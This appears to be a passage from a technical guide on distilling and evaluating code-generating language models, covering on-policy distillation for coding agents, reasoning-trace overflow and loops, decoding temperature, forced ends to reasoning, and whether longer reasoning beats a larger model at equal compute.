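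Thinking Machines Lab also reports a saving of 50 to 100 times over reinforcement learning, but the teacher in that experiment was a model the company had just trained with reinforcement learning. The saving applies only to copying a skill that another model has already learned. The company sells a training service that supports the method, so it has a commercial interest in these comparisons.

### On-policy distillation for coding agents

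Repair sessions weaken some of these arguments, because the student has to run commands in a real repository and the teacher has to read histories that can exceed 128,000 tokens. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method still works. The team, from Baidu and several universities, used about 4,000 to 5,000 issues per run, with one session per issue. They masked the tool output and kept failed sessions.

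The experiment compared two losses. One is computed only on the token the student wrote, and the other on the student's 128 most probable tokens at each point. The scores are averages over four runs. "Offline" refers to a variant that uses less compute.

| Student | Teacher | Training | Verified (%) | Pro (%) | Multilingual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | none | none | 57.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
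| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B | fine-tuning on teacher's sessions | 54.8 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B | on-policy, 128 tokens | 60.5 | 39.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B | on-policy, written token | 61.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | none | none | 59.9 | 35.8 | 41.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-5.2 | on-policy, written token | 60.4 | 37.1 | 45.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-5.2 | offline, written token | 60.4 | 37.5 | 44.6 |
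| GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | offline, written token | 62.5 | 39.7 | 46.2 |

On-policy distillation improved both students on every benchmark in the table, by 0.5 to 4.6 points. The gains are modest, but these students were already capable agents. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 57.9 percent on Verified, while the students in *SWE-Next* started below 5 percent.

Ordinary fine-tuning lost 3 points, but He and colleagues included the teacher's failed sessions in its training data to match the on-policy runs. They acknowledge that training only on successful sessions would probably recover part of the gap, so the experiment doesn't show that on-policy distillation beats the standard recipe. Unfiltered sessions did help the student in *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*, but that student had about 40 times as many sessions to learn from and started from a lower score.

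The last row of the table is useful to teams whose preferred teacher comes from a different model family than their student. DeepSeek and GLM models split text into tokens differently, so the teacher's probabilities don't line up with the student's tokens. He et al. matched the pieces that covered the same characters and averaged over the rest. Even with this crude method, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was a better teacher for GLM-4.5-Air than the same-family GLM-5.2 was.

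### The offline variant

In the ordinary version, the student produces new sessions throughout training, so the student, the teacher and the training software all need processors at the same time. In the offline variant, the untrained student attempts every issue once, the teacher scores those sessions once, and training then uses the stored scores. This reduced GPU-hours by 59.4 percent for Qwen and 72.6 percent for GLM.

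| Student | Ordinary version | Offline total | Student's sessions | Teacher's scoring | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,024 | 416 | 176 | 48 | 192 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 2,808 | 768 | 368 | 160 | 240 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the offline variant cuts the cost from about $2,050 to $830 for Qwen and from about $5,600 to $1,540 for GLM. It also needs only 32 processors at once instead of 64. The teacher's scoring makes up only 12 and 21 percent of the offline cost, so a team could afford a larger teacher. Running the student's sessions costs two to four times as much as the scoring.

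The stored sessions can go out of date as the student changes, but this did little harm in a single pass over about 4,000 issues. With the same student, teacher and loss, the offline version scored between 2.2 points lower and 2.9 points higher than the ordinary one, with no clear pattern. A longer run would move the student further from its stored sessions, but He and colleagues found little benefit from training past one pass. The offline variant is the sensible one to try first.

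### When the loss falls but the agent gets worse

When GLM-4.5-Air was trained with the 128-token loss, the loss fell overall, but the agent repeated itself more and more until it was useless. The same loss had worked for Qwen, and GLM stayed stable when trained with a loss that scored only the written token.

He and colleagues trace a possible cause to the tokens that the loss leaves out. At each point, it computes

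$$\ell = \sum_{v \in S} \frac{p(v)}{Z} \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where S is the set of scored tokens and Z is the student's total probability for them, which training treats as a constant. Over the whole vocabulary, a student can't lower every probability at once, because they must add up to 1. Over a limited set it can. It can reduce the loss by giving all the scored tokens less probability than the teacher does and moving the remainder to tokens that nobody scores.

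They demonstrate this with an artificial vocabulary of 102 tokens and a loss that scores two of them. The student starts with 80 percent of its probability on those two tokens and the teacher has 90 percent, so the student should learn to put more probability on them. The table shows the result after 40 updates.

| Measure | Start | Two-token loss | Written-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability outside the scored tokens (%) | 20.0 | 45.6 | 14.0 |
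| Value of the two-token loss | −0.117 | −0.502 | |
| True reverse KL | 0.054 | 0.430 | 0.015 |

The two-token loss improved steadily while the student's true distance from the teacher grew eightfold. Training on the written-token loss, computed here as an exact average, brought the student closer to the teacher.

This example shows how the loss can mislead, but it doesn't reproduce the repetition, so the explanation for GLM remains a hypothesis. GLM more often generated tokens to which its teacher assigned very low probability, which may have pushed more probability into the unscored part of the vocabulary. Qwen's predictions matched its teacher's more closely from the start.

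As with single answers, a team should test every checkpoint instead of relying on the loss. It should run each one as an agent on a few dozen issues outside the training set and record the share solved, the share of sessions that reach the turn limit and the amount of repeated text. If the loss covers only a limited set of tokens, the team should also track how much of the student's probability lies outside that set, and stop the run if that share keeps rising.

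## Measuring the cost of reasoning at each use

A reasoning trace and the program that follows it share one output token limit. If the trace reaches that limit, the user pays for the longest possible answer and gets no code. A team therefore needs to know how many tokens its model writes and how many of them lead to a working program.

### What to record

The basic test runs one model on the same problems with reasoning on and with it off, under the same token limit. To turn reasoning off, the team inserts an empty trace at the start of the answer, so the model goes straight to its program. Some models, such as Qwen3-8B, have a built-in switch for this.

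The table shows invented results for 100 problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. In the last column, the software ends the reasoning after 12,000 tokens and makes the model answer.

| Measure | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning ended at 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (%) | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| Overflow rate (%) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Mean tokens per problem | 1,500 | 13,600 | 9,800 |
| Tokens per correct answer | 3,300 | 22,700 | 15,300 |

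The last row comes from

$$\text{tokens per correct answer} = \frac{\text{all tokens generated}}{\text{problems solved}} = \frac{\text{mean tokens per problem}}{\text{pass@1}}$$

With reasoning on, 80 runs finish after an average of 9,000 tokens and 20 runs overflow at 32,000. Together they use 1.36 million tokens and solve 60 problems. The overflowed runs use 47 percent of the tokens and solve no problems, which caps the score at 80 percent.

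Turning reasoning off uses fewer tokens per correct answer here, but solves 15 fewer problems. Reasoning uses about 81,000 extra tokens for each additional problem solved (1.21 million divided by 15). Whether it is worth using depends on what else could solve those problems.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Reasoning as a Resource*, argue that code benchmarks should report tokens and waiting time alongside accuracy, because two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in both. A team should also record how long the slowest 5 percent of runs take, because the mean doesn't show the longest waits. At 50 tokens a second, a run that runs out of room at 32,000 tokens keeps the user waiting for almost 11 minutes.

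### Seven models with the same limit

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, took most of these measurements on seven open-weight reasoning models. They counted a run as overflow if it reached 32,000 tokens without closing its reasoning trace, and did not search the unfinished trace for code.

Three of the models are from the Qwen3 family, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a fourth is Olmo-3-7B. The other three are students of DeepSeek's reasoning models: DeepSeek's own 8-billion-parameter Llama student and two 7-billion-parameter models from Nvidia. One Nvidia model is for general reasoning and the other is for code. Nvidia's *OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-7B* lists the OpenCodeReasoning dataset as the code model's training data and a short-answer Qwen model as its starting point.

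| Benchmark | Problems | Task |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 542 | write a short Python function |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | write practical Python code that uses libraries |
| LiveCodeBench | 342 | solve a contest problem |
| CodeContests | 165 | solve a contest problem |
| CRUXEval, output | 800 | predict what a short function returns |
| CRUXEval, input | 800 | find an input that produces a given result |

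The two CRUXEval tasks need only a short answer, so almost all of a long output must be reasoning. Each model attempted each problem once, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This setup makes the results easy to reproduce but also creates the study's main weakness.

### Where reasoning helped

Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score by 25 points on LiveCodeBench (342 problems) and 30 points on CodeContests (165 problems). These gains are too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is at most about 4 points on LiveCodeBench and 6 points on CodeContests. On the CRUXEval tasks, the three Qwen models scored an average of 34 points higher with reasoning.

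Neither setting was consistently better on EvalPlus and BigCodeBench. A team whose users mostly want short functions or routine library code may therefore pay for long traces and get no reliable gain.

The distilled models benefited much less from reasoning, even on contest problems. DeepSeek's Llama student did poorly on these problems with or without reasoning. Nvidia's code model gained slightly from reasoning on CodeContests, and its general model hardly changed. On CRUXEval, both Nvidia models often scored higher with reasoning off.

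This is a poor result for models trained specifically to reason. But it doesn't show that their reasoning is useless, because a run that overflows scores zero no matter how good its trace is.

### How often the models overflowed

Overflow was most common on contest problems. For several model-benchmark pairs, more than half of the runs used all 32,000 tokens without starting an answer. Overflow was generally rare on the short functions in EvalPlus, but Nvidia's general model overflowed on 27.7 percent of them. Among the Qwen models, overflow fell sharply as size increased, and the 32-billion-parameter model almost never overflowed outside the contest benchmarks.

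Long programs don't seem to be the main cause of overflow. BigCodeBench requires complete programs, yet it generally produced less overflow than the contest problems. All three distilled models often overflowed when they had to find an input for CRUXEval, where the answer takes only a few tokens.

Qwen3-8B overflowed on an average of 21.4 percent of problems across the six benchmark settings. The Llama student and Nvidia's code model had the highest averages. Even with the prompt that reduced overflow most, the Llama student overflowed on more than 34 percent of problems and Nvidia's model, despite specialising in code, on more than 45 percent.

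Qwen3-8B wrote about 11,000 tokens per problem. The 21.4 percent of runs that overflowed at 32,000 tokens contributed about 6,800 of these, or 62 percent. Nvidia's code model wrote about 20,000 tokens per problem, and at least 14,400 of these, or 72 percent, came from runs that never produced an answer. For either model, stopping such runs earlier would save many more tokens than shortening successful traces.

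### Loops

Twist and colleagues found a repeating loop in 94 percent of the overflowed runs. The share was between 85 and 100 percent for every model except Olmo, at 62 percent. Their software takes the last 64 characters of a trace, finds their previous occurrence and checks how far back the repetition goes. It reports a loop only if the repeated part covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. It can miss a model that repeats an idea in different words, so the true share could be higher.

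Long traces don't always end in a loop. Among runs that spent more than 16,000 tokens on reasoning, 22 percent had no detected loop. Among those that still gave an answer, 99 percent had none. The search for loops starts at the end of the trace and misses any loop that the model has already left, so these figures can't be used to tell how often models escape loops.

### Asking for less reasoning, or forcing an end

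Twist and colleagues first tried to control the reasoning by adding an instruction to the prompt. They tested four versions, in which they asked the model to reason briefly, to stay within a budget of 8,000 tokens, to consider only key points such as inputs and edge cases, or to write a plan before the solution.

They then tried forcing the trace to end, following the method Muennighoff and colleagues used in *s1*. The software counts the tokens in the trace and adds the closing tag if the trace is still open at the chosen limit. The model then has to continue with its answer, which can use whatever remains of the 32,000 tokens. They tested limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000.

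| Model | With added instructions | Best forced end, compared with normal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | overflow fell from 21.4 to 3.6 percent with the key-points prompt | higher score |
| Qwen3-32B | lost 17 to 19 points with two of the prompts | equal or slightly higher score |
| Olmo-3-7B | prompts for brevity reduced overflow | higher score |
| Llama student, 8 billion | overflow stayed above 34 percent | higher score |
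| Nvidia code model | overflow stayed above 45 percent | almost 20 points higher |
| Nvidia general model | every prompt increased overflow | best score with no reasoning |

The prompts' effects varied by model. The key-points prompt nearly eliminated overflow in Qwen3-8B at about the same accuracy, but it was one of the two that lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, which had little overflow to begin with. The 8,000-token budget largely preserved Qwen3-32B's accuracy but had little effect on most models' trace lengths. Only Olmo's traces became clearly shorter, with the share over 8,000 tokens falling from 36 to 22 percent.

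One likely reason is that models can't judge or control the length of their own reasoning, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports of DeepSeek-R1. Its students were trained on traces written without a length limit. Without examples of a request for brevity followed by a short trace, a student is unlikely to learn to connect the two.

Reasoning can be forced to end even when the model would not stop on its own. This helped Nvidia's code model most, with an average gain of almost 20 points across all six benchmark settings, which suggests that many of its unfinished traces already contained enough for a correct answer. Those settings include the two CRUXEval tasks, where the model often did better with no reasoning at all, so the improvement in writing programs could be smaller.

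The best token limit depends on the task. On CRUXEval, the Qwen models got most of the benefit within the first few thousand tokens. On contest problems, the two larger Qwen models and both Nvidia models generally kept improving as the limit rose. A team with both kinds of work should set separate limits, since a single limit would either waste tokens on easy tasks or cut off useful reasoning on hard ones.

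The reported gains are also somewhat optimistic because Twist and colleagues chose each model's best prompt and limit using the same problems they report results on. A team has to choose its limit in advance. It also needs software that can intervene while the model is writing, which a closed model's provider may not offer.

### Why averages exaggerate tokens per correct answer

For Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning off reduced the mean output from about 11,000 to 1,900 tokens, and tokens per correct answer from about 32,000 to 8,100. But 1,900 tokens is still long for a short program. Twist and colleagues note that a model can reason in its answer even when its trace is empty, so turning reasoning off doesn't remove all of it.

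The Llama student shows a much larger difference, using about 300,000 tokens per correct answer with normal reasoning and 61,000 with the best forced end. But dividing its mean output of about 15,000 tokens by its average pass@1 of about 29 percent gives only about 52,000 tokens per correct answer.

The difference comes from the order of the calculation. Twist and colleagues calculated tokens per correct answer for each benchmark setting and then averaged the six results with equal weight. If a model solves almost nothing on one benchmark, its figure there becomes enormous and dominates the average. These invented results have roughly the same overall output and accuracy as the Llama student's:

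| Benchmarks | Mean tokens | Problems solved | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five easier ones, each | 13,000 | 34.5% | 37,700 |
| One hard one | 25,000 | 3 of 165 | 1,375,000 |
| Average of the six results | | | 261,000 |

If the model solved two of the hard problems instead of three, the reported average would rise by more than 100,000 tokens, to 375,000, although the model's behaviour would hardly have changed.

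The same effect exaggerates the benefit of the forced end. Judging by the published averages, correct answers took about a fifth as many tokens with it. But the Llama student with the forced end wrote 7,900 tokens on average and solved at least 29 percent of problems, or at most about 27,000 tokens per correct answer. Compared with 52,000, that is still a substantial saving of about half or somewhat more.

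A team should divide the total number of tokens by the number of correct answers, using a set of problems that reflects its work. It should report hard problems separately, because a total that consists mostly of easy problems can hide how many tokens the hard ones use. It should also be careful when comparing model families, because each family splits text into tokens differently.

### Testing the weak point

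Greedy decoding, a common choice for code benchmarks, works badly for many reasoning models. The usage notes for *DeepSeek-R1* recommend a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 for the model and its students, including in benchmark tests, to prevent endless repetition. Qwen also warns of repetition and tells users not to use greedy decoding when Qwen3-8B is reasoning. The loops in the overflow study could therefore be partly due to the decoding setting used in the test.

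The choice of decoding method also affects the comparison between reasoning on and off. For one of its 4-billion-parameter models, Nvidia (2025) recommends a temperature of 0.6 with reasoning on and greedy decoding with reasoning off. A test that uses greedy decoding for both therefore follows the recommendation only for the runs without reasoning. This probably does not inflate the gains for Qwen3-32B, but the poor results for the distilled models may understate their performance.

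Temperature T changes the probability of each token from p to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can trap a student. The researchers trained a small model on walks through an artificial graph, where a path from the start leads to a junction with five branches. At the junction, the training walks took the correct branch 70 percent of the time and went back to the start 30 percent of the time. Going back is easy to learn. If the student can't learn which branch is correct, it splits the 70 percent evenly and gives each branch 14 percent. Going back, at 30 percent, is then its most probable choice, although the training walks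 usually went forward.

The formula gives the following chances at the junction.

| Temperature | Goes back (%) | Takes some branch (%) | Goes back 10 times in a row (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 58 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 70 | less than 0.01 |

At a temperature of 0.6, this student would almost never stay stuck in a loop. A real model may escape less easily. Pipis and colleagues found that models assigned a higher probability to repeating a text the longer they had repeated it.

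A higher temperature gets the student moving but doesn't teach it which branch is right. In a version where the training walks sometimes took wrong branches, the student at a temperature of 1 needed 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would need 25. The student reached the goal 72 percent of the time, while a perfect learner would almost always reach it.

Pipis and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models on problems from the AIME mathematics exam. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures and counted an answer as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter student from the OpenThoughts project looped in 30 percent of its answers and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4 percent. Among DeepSeek's distilled Qwen students, the 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76 percent of its answers and the 32-billion-parameter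 model in 37 percent. Harder problems also caused more loops. The OpenThoughts student looped in 51 percent of its answers to harder problems and 13 percent of its answers to easier ones.

Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, including in the 8-billion-parameter Llama student that Twist and colleagues tested. But the OpenThoughts students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher, QwQ-32B. In one case, Pipis and colleagues took the text a student had written just before it began to loop and had the teacher continue it with greedy decoding. The teacher made progress from there, so the text hadn't made a loop unavoidable.

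These results cover mathematics. They suggest that a team generating code at the recommended temperature would see lower overflow rates than Twist and colleagues reported, but they don't show how much lower. Nvidia's code model overflowed on about 45 percent of problems, and at least 85 percent of those overflowing runs contained loops. If a higher temperature removed every loop and all the looping runs then finished, the model would overflow on at most 7 percent of problems. The real improvement would be smaller, because some runs that avoided a loop would keep reasoning until they reached the limit.

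Forcing runs to end would also bring a smaller gain at a higher temperature, because fewer would get stuck. It would still limit the compute used by the longest runs.

### Code models at the recommended temperature

Ahmad and colleagues tested the student models trained on OpenCodeReasoning at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0. The best results came at 0.6 and 0.7, so they used 0.6, with a limit of 30,720 tokens. Endless loops still occurred, but only to a limited extent.

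The 7-billion-parameter student solved 95.4 percent of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Solving a problem requires a finished answer, so at most 4.6 percent of those runs can have overflowed. Nvidia's later code model, tested with greedy decoding, overflowed on more than 45 percent of a wider mix of problems. The models and problem sets differ, so the gap can't all be attributed to temperature, but it is large enough to make the greedy results a poor forecast of normal use.

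Ahmad and colleagues also measured how many tokens their 32-billion-parameter students generated before answering. The students used 20 to 30 percent fewer tokens than QwQ-32B on easy, medium and hard problems, and scored about the same on LiveCodeBench (about 61.7 percent compared with 61.3). Their tokens per correct answer should therefore also be about 20 to 30 percent lower. The students' traces were close in length to those of their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, whereas the small OpenThoughts students produced longer traces than their teacher. This suggests that a larger student can match its teacher's trace length more closely.

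Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens did not substantially improve these models' performance on hard problems, so most of the extra tokens must have gone into answers that were still wrong or unfinished. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* similarly finds that each problem has a best length of reasoning, beyond which accuracy falls.

Ahmad and colleagues compared the traces of correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem. Checking the work and dividing the problem into parts each took up a larger share of the trace in the correct attempts on 58 percent of problems. For backtracking, the figure was 49 percent, which suggests no advantage. A model that keeps changing its approach uses tokens without necessarily getting closer to an answer.

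A limit of 16,000 tokens doesn't suit every model. DeepCoder scored 12 points higher when its limit rose from 16,000 to 32,000, probably because reinforcement learning had made its answers longer. Student models trained on shortened traces may need a much lower limit.

### Finding a limit for a new model

The seven models in the overflow study date from 2025, and newer ones often need different settings. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 1.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Together AI, a hosting company. Together AI warns that lower temperatures can make the reasoning collapse, and advises users to control length with a token limit instead. Nvidia (2026) also recommends 1.0 for Nemotron 3 Super, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Newer models may still get stuck in loops. One user's post, *Qwen 3.8 get stuck in massive 20k–50k token thinking loops on SGLang?*, describes them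 in a recent 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, though a single report doesn't show how common they are.

A team can find a suitable limit without repeating every run at every setting:

1. **Collect a few hundred problems from real use.** Divide them into two halves with the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

2. **Run the first half with reasoning on and off.** Use the developer's recommended temperature for each mode, make several attempts per problem and allow the largest output that the team could afford. Save every trace.

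3. **Try forced ends on the saved traces.** Cut each trace that runs past 4,000 tokens at that point, add the closing tag and have the model write only the answer. Repeat this at 8,000, 16,000 and so on. The model doesn't have to write the reasoning again, so each extra limit costs little more than the answers and the time to read the trace.

4. **Choose a setting for each kind of task.** Compare pass@1, the overflow rate, mean tokens and tokens per correct answer. If reasoning adds nothing on routine tasks, turn it off for them.

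5. **Confirm the choice on the second half.** This avoids the optimism that comes from choosing and testing a limit on the same problems. Run the whole process live this time, and record the waiting times as well.

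## Does longer reasoning beat a larger model for the same compute?

Turning reasoning on and off in one model shows what the trace adds at that size, but not whether the trace was the best use of the computation. Reasoning traces are several times as long as direct answers, so a team could use the same computation to train and run a larger model that answers directly.

### What the same budget buys

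The estimate of training costs counted two operations per parameter for each token that a model writes. The same rule gives the approximate cost of an answer in floating-point operations, or FLOPs:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

The table is based on the token counts that Twist and colleagues reported for Qwen3-8B and on the assumption that larger models answering directly would generate as many tokens as Qwen3-8B does without reasoning.

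| Model | Tokens per problem | Trillion FLOPs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning | 11,000 | 176 |
| 8 billion, direct | 1,900 | 30 |
| 14 billion, direct | 1,900 | 53 |
| 32 billion, direct | 1,900 | 122 |
| 46 billion, direct | 1,900 | 175 |

The compute that the small reasoning model uses could instead run a model almost six times its size, with 46 billion parameters, that answers directly. Longer reasoning is the better use of that compute only if the small model outperforms the larger one, which is much harder than outperforming its own answers with reasoning turned off.

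### A controlled comparison

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, trained student models for this kind of comparison. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered every prompt both with and without a reasoning trace, producing 1.6 million pairs of answers. About 1.3 million pairs cover general subjects, including some coding, and 300,000 cover mathematics.

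The researchers trained two copies of each student, one on each kind of answer, with one pass over the data and no reinforcement learning. The students were five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts, teacher and starting models were the same, so any difference in the results should come from the form of the answers. The short answers still contain some working. In two mathematics examples from the paper, the reasoning versions are 8 and 9.5 times as long as the short ones.

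The study uses 12 benchmarks, half of them in mathematics. Some are multiple choice, and others are open-ended. On open-ended tasks and multiple-choice mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning student matched or came close to the 14-billion-parameter short-answer student. Reasoning helped less consistently on general multiple-choice questions, where short-answer training remained competitive for students under 1.5 billion parameters.

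This is an impressive result for a small model, but the small reasoning student used about 1.5 times as much computation as the large short-answer one for similar accuracy. The larger student has 4.7 times as many parameters, but reasoning made open-ended answers take about 7 times as much computation. The small student may still suit a team whose hardware can't hold the larger model.

### Reading a Pareto frontier

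Boizard and colleagues plotted accuracy against compute to find the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model compared scores at least as well with less compute, or better with the same compute. These invented scores illustrate this, assuming 1,000 tokens for a short answer and 7,000 for one with reasoning.

| Student | Trillion FLOPs | Score (%) | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
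| 3 billion, short answers | 6 | 40 | yes |
| 14 billion, short answers | 28 | 55 | yes |
| 3 billion, reasoning | 42 | 54 | no |
| 14 billion, reasoning | 196 | 70 | yes |

The 3-billion-parameter reasoning student is not on the frontier because the larger short-answer student scores higher and uses less compute. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning student uses by far the most compute, but it is on the frontier because no model that uses less reaches 70 percent.

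The results for the compute needed to run the students were similar. Boizard and colleagues found short-answer students on the frontier in every group of tasks. Larger reasoning students came closer to it, especially above 7 billion parameters, while the short-answer students' scores began to level off.

The model that uses the least compute in a comparison is always on the frontier, so the presence of a short-answer model there shows little about short answers as a group. It matters more how short-answer scores change beyond 14 billion parameters, the largest size in the experiment. If they stay level, a team that needs higher accuracy has to use reasoning, however much compute it takes, but if they start to rise again, a larger short-answer model could be the better choice.

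### Mixing short answers and reasoning

Training on a mix of short answers and reasoning was more efficient than training on reasoning alone. Boizard and colleagues varied the share of prompts with reasoning answers from 0 to 100 percent, training first on the short answers and then on the reasoning. Students trained only on short answers stayed on the frontier of performance against training compute. Students trained on 25, 50 or 75 percent reasoning also reached it, but those trained only on reasoning never did. The model size at which reasoning became efficient depended on the task, from 0.5 billion parameters on general open-ended tasks to 7 billion on general multiple choice.

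Training on the mixtures was efficient because it took less compute than training on reasoning alone, not because it produced more accurate models. If a reasoning example is 7 times as long as a short answer, a dataset with 25 percent reasoning has 2.5 times as many tokens as one with only short answers, and a dataset with 50 percent has 4 times as many. On general multiple-choice tasks, accuracy stopped improving at about 25 percent reasoning. On open-ended mathematics, it kept rising as the share of reasoning grew, so a team with similar tasks would lose some accuracy by using a mixture to save training compute.

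Mixing the two kinds from the start gave less predictable results. When reasoning made up 25 to 50 percent of the mix, students beat the short-answer baseline in mathematics and kept their answers concise. Above 50 percent, they switched abruptly to long traces. The prompt did not specify which kind of answer to give.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to give the user that choice. Qwen's developers trained their smaller models on teacher outputs from both modes, then used on-policy distillation in both. A flag in the prompt selects the mode. A team that handles both easy and hard requests should probably label its training examples this way, so it can use short answers where they are good enough.

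The order of training also matters. When Boizard and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning students on short mathematics answers, those students did no better than students trained only on short answers, and the smaller ones often did worse. A team that wants to keep the reasoning should not finish with short-answer training.

### What the training comparison leaves out

The published figures for training compute include the student but not the teacher. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses about 22 billion parameters for each token, so writing one token takes about 44 billion FLOPs. Training a 3-billion-parameter student on that token takes about 18 billion. *Introspective X Training* (2026), a paper on adding written feedback to training data, does include the one-time compute for running the model that writes the feedback.

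Including the teacher's compute makes a large difference. The table shows the compute per token of the short answer, again assuming the reasoning answer is 7 times as long.

| Student | Student's training (billion FLOPs) | Teacher's writing (billion FLOPs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, short answers | 84 | 44 | 128 |
| 3 billion, reasoning | 126 | 308 | 434 |

The reasoning student costs 1.5 times as much to train as the short-answer student, and 3.4 times as much if the team also generates the data. Using a public dataset removes most of this extra cost.

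The frontier also omits students trained on anything other than the 1.3 million general examples, which may understate the case for reasoning. Reasoning students with more than 3 billion parameters did about as well in mathematics when trained on the 300,000 mathematics examples alone. A specialised student may therefore need far less training than the frontier suggests, and a code team's student would normally be specialised.

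### How far the results apply to code

Boizard and colleagues did not test whether a student model can write a working program, and they suggest code as a subject for future work. Their general training data included some coding, but their six benchmarks outside mathematics cover common sense, general knowledge, reading comprehension and following instructions. Their results on open-ended mathematics are probably the best guide to code, and give reason to expect a large benefit from reasoning.

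No published study appears to have trained code students on both kinds of answers and compared them at equal compute. Twist and colleagues compared modes within the same model, so computation varied while model size stayed fixed. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) does the same with Qwen3-32B on 866 code-generation and bug-fixing tasks. *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (2025) gives a 32-billion-parameter agent more computation on SWE-bench Verified as an alternative to using a larger model, but it does not test the two at equal compute.

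The scores of existing models offer some indirect evidence. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives these scores on LiveCodeBench problems from October 2024 to February 2025. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the number they use determines the computation per token.

| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Used per token (billion) | Direct (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
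| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 72 | 72 | 30.7 | |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 32 | 31.3 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 33.1 | |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 35.3 | 70.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 | 17 | 37.2 | |
| DeepSeek's Llama student | 70 | 70 | | 54.5 |

The direct scores differ by only 6.5 points, although the largest model has 21 times as many parameters as the smallest. If Qwen3-32B writes six times as many tokens when it reasons, a model that answers directly could use about 190 billion parameters per token for the same compute. No model in the table uses that many. To match Qwen3-32B with reasoning, such a model would have to score about 30 points higher than any of the direct models here, and the direct scores give no sign that size alone would achieve this. On contest problems, longer reasoning is very likely the better use of compute for a student of this quality.

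The difference in prompts somewhat exaggerates the gap. Qwen tested direct answers with the benchmark's official prompt, which tells the model to return only the program, and removed that restriction when testing reasoning. A direct model might have scored higher if it had been allowed to work through the problem briefly.

Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5-4B, still reason at length before their code when reasoning is turned off. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) ran this model with reasoning off on 40 LiveCodeBench problems of easy or medium difficulty, and half of its answers reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. A team should therefore use measured token counts in the formula rather than assume that direct answers are short.

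The case for small students is weaker. In DeepSeek's own tests, its 7-billion-parameter student scored 37.6 percent on LiveCodeBench, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 36.2 percent with direct answers. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.3 times as many parameters per token, so the student uses less compute only if its answers are less than 5.3 times as long. They are probably longer than that, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote about ten times as many tokens as GPT-4o on mathematics problems. The 14-billion-parameter student probably used more compute per answer too, but it scored 53.1 percent, well above all the direct models.

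Reasoning may be a poor choice for simpler programming tasks. *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (2025) tested models on turning questions into database queries. TinyLlama, a short-answer model with 1.1 billion parameters, was 57 percent more accurate in relative terms than a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion. The largest short-answer model was about eight times as accurate as the reasoning model. The models had different training, so reasoning may not explain the gap. But the result fits the overflow study, which found no reliable gain from reasoning on short functions or routine library code.

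### Spending the budget on more attempts

A team can also use the same compute to run a short-answer model several times. At the token counts in the first table, one reasoning answer from the 8-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as three direct answers from a 14-billion-parameter model or six from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

*The Larger the Better?* (2024) compared smaller and larger models on code generation at equal compute, without reasoning traces. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, run several times, beat larger ones by up to 15 percent. This advantage depended on having tests to identify a correct program. When another language model ranked the attempts instead, the small models did worse than a larger model.

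Extra attempts are attractive for a team with good tests, because they need no reasoning data and a user can receive the first program that passes. Without tests, the team needs another way to choose a program. *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) describes one method, CodeT, which generates tests and selects programs according to how far their results agree. Extra attempts also help little when the model almost never solves the problem, and a reasoning model is most likely to justify its cost in those cases.

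### Long traces cost more than the formula suggests

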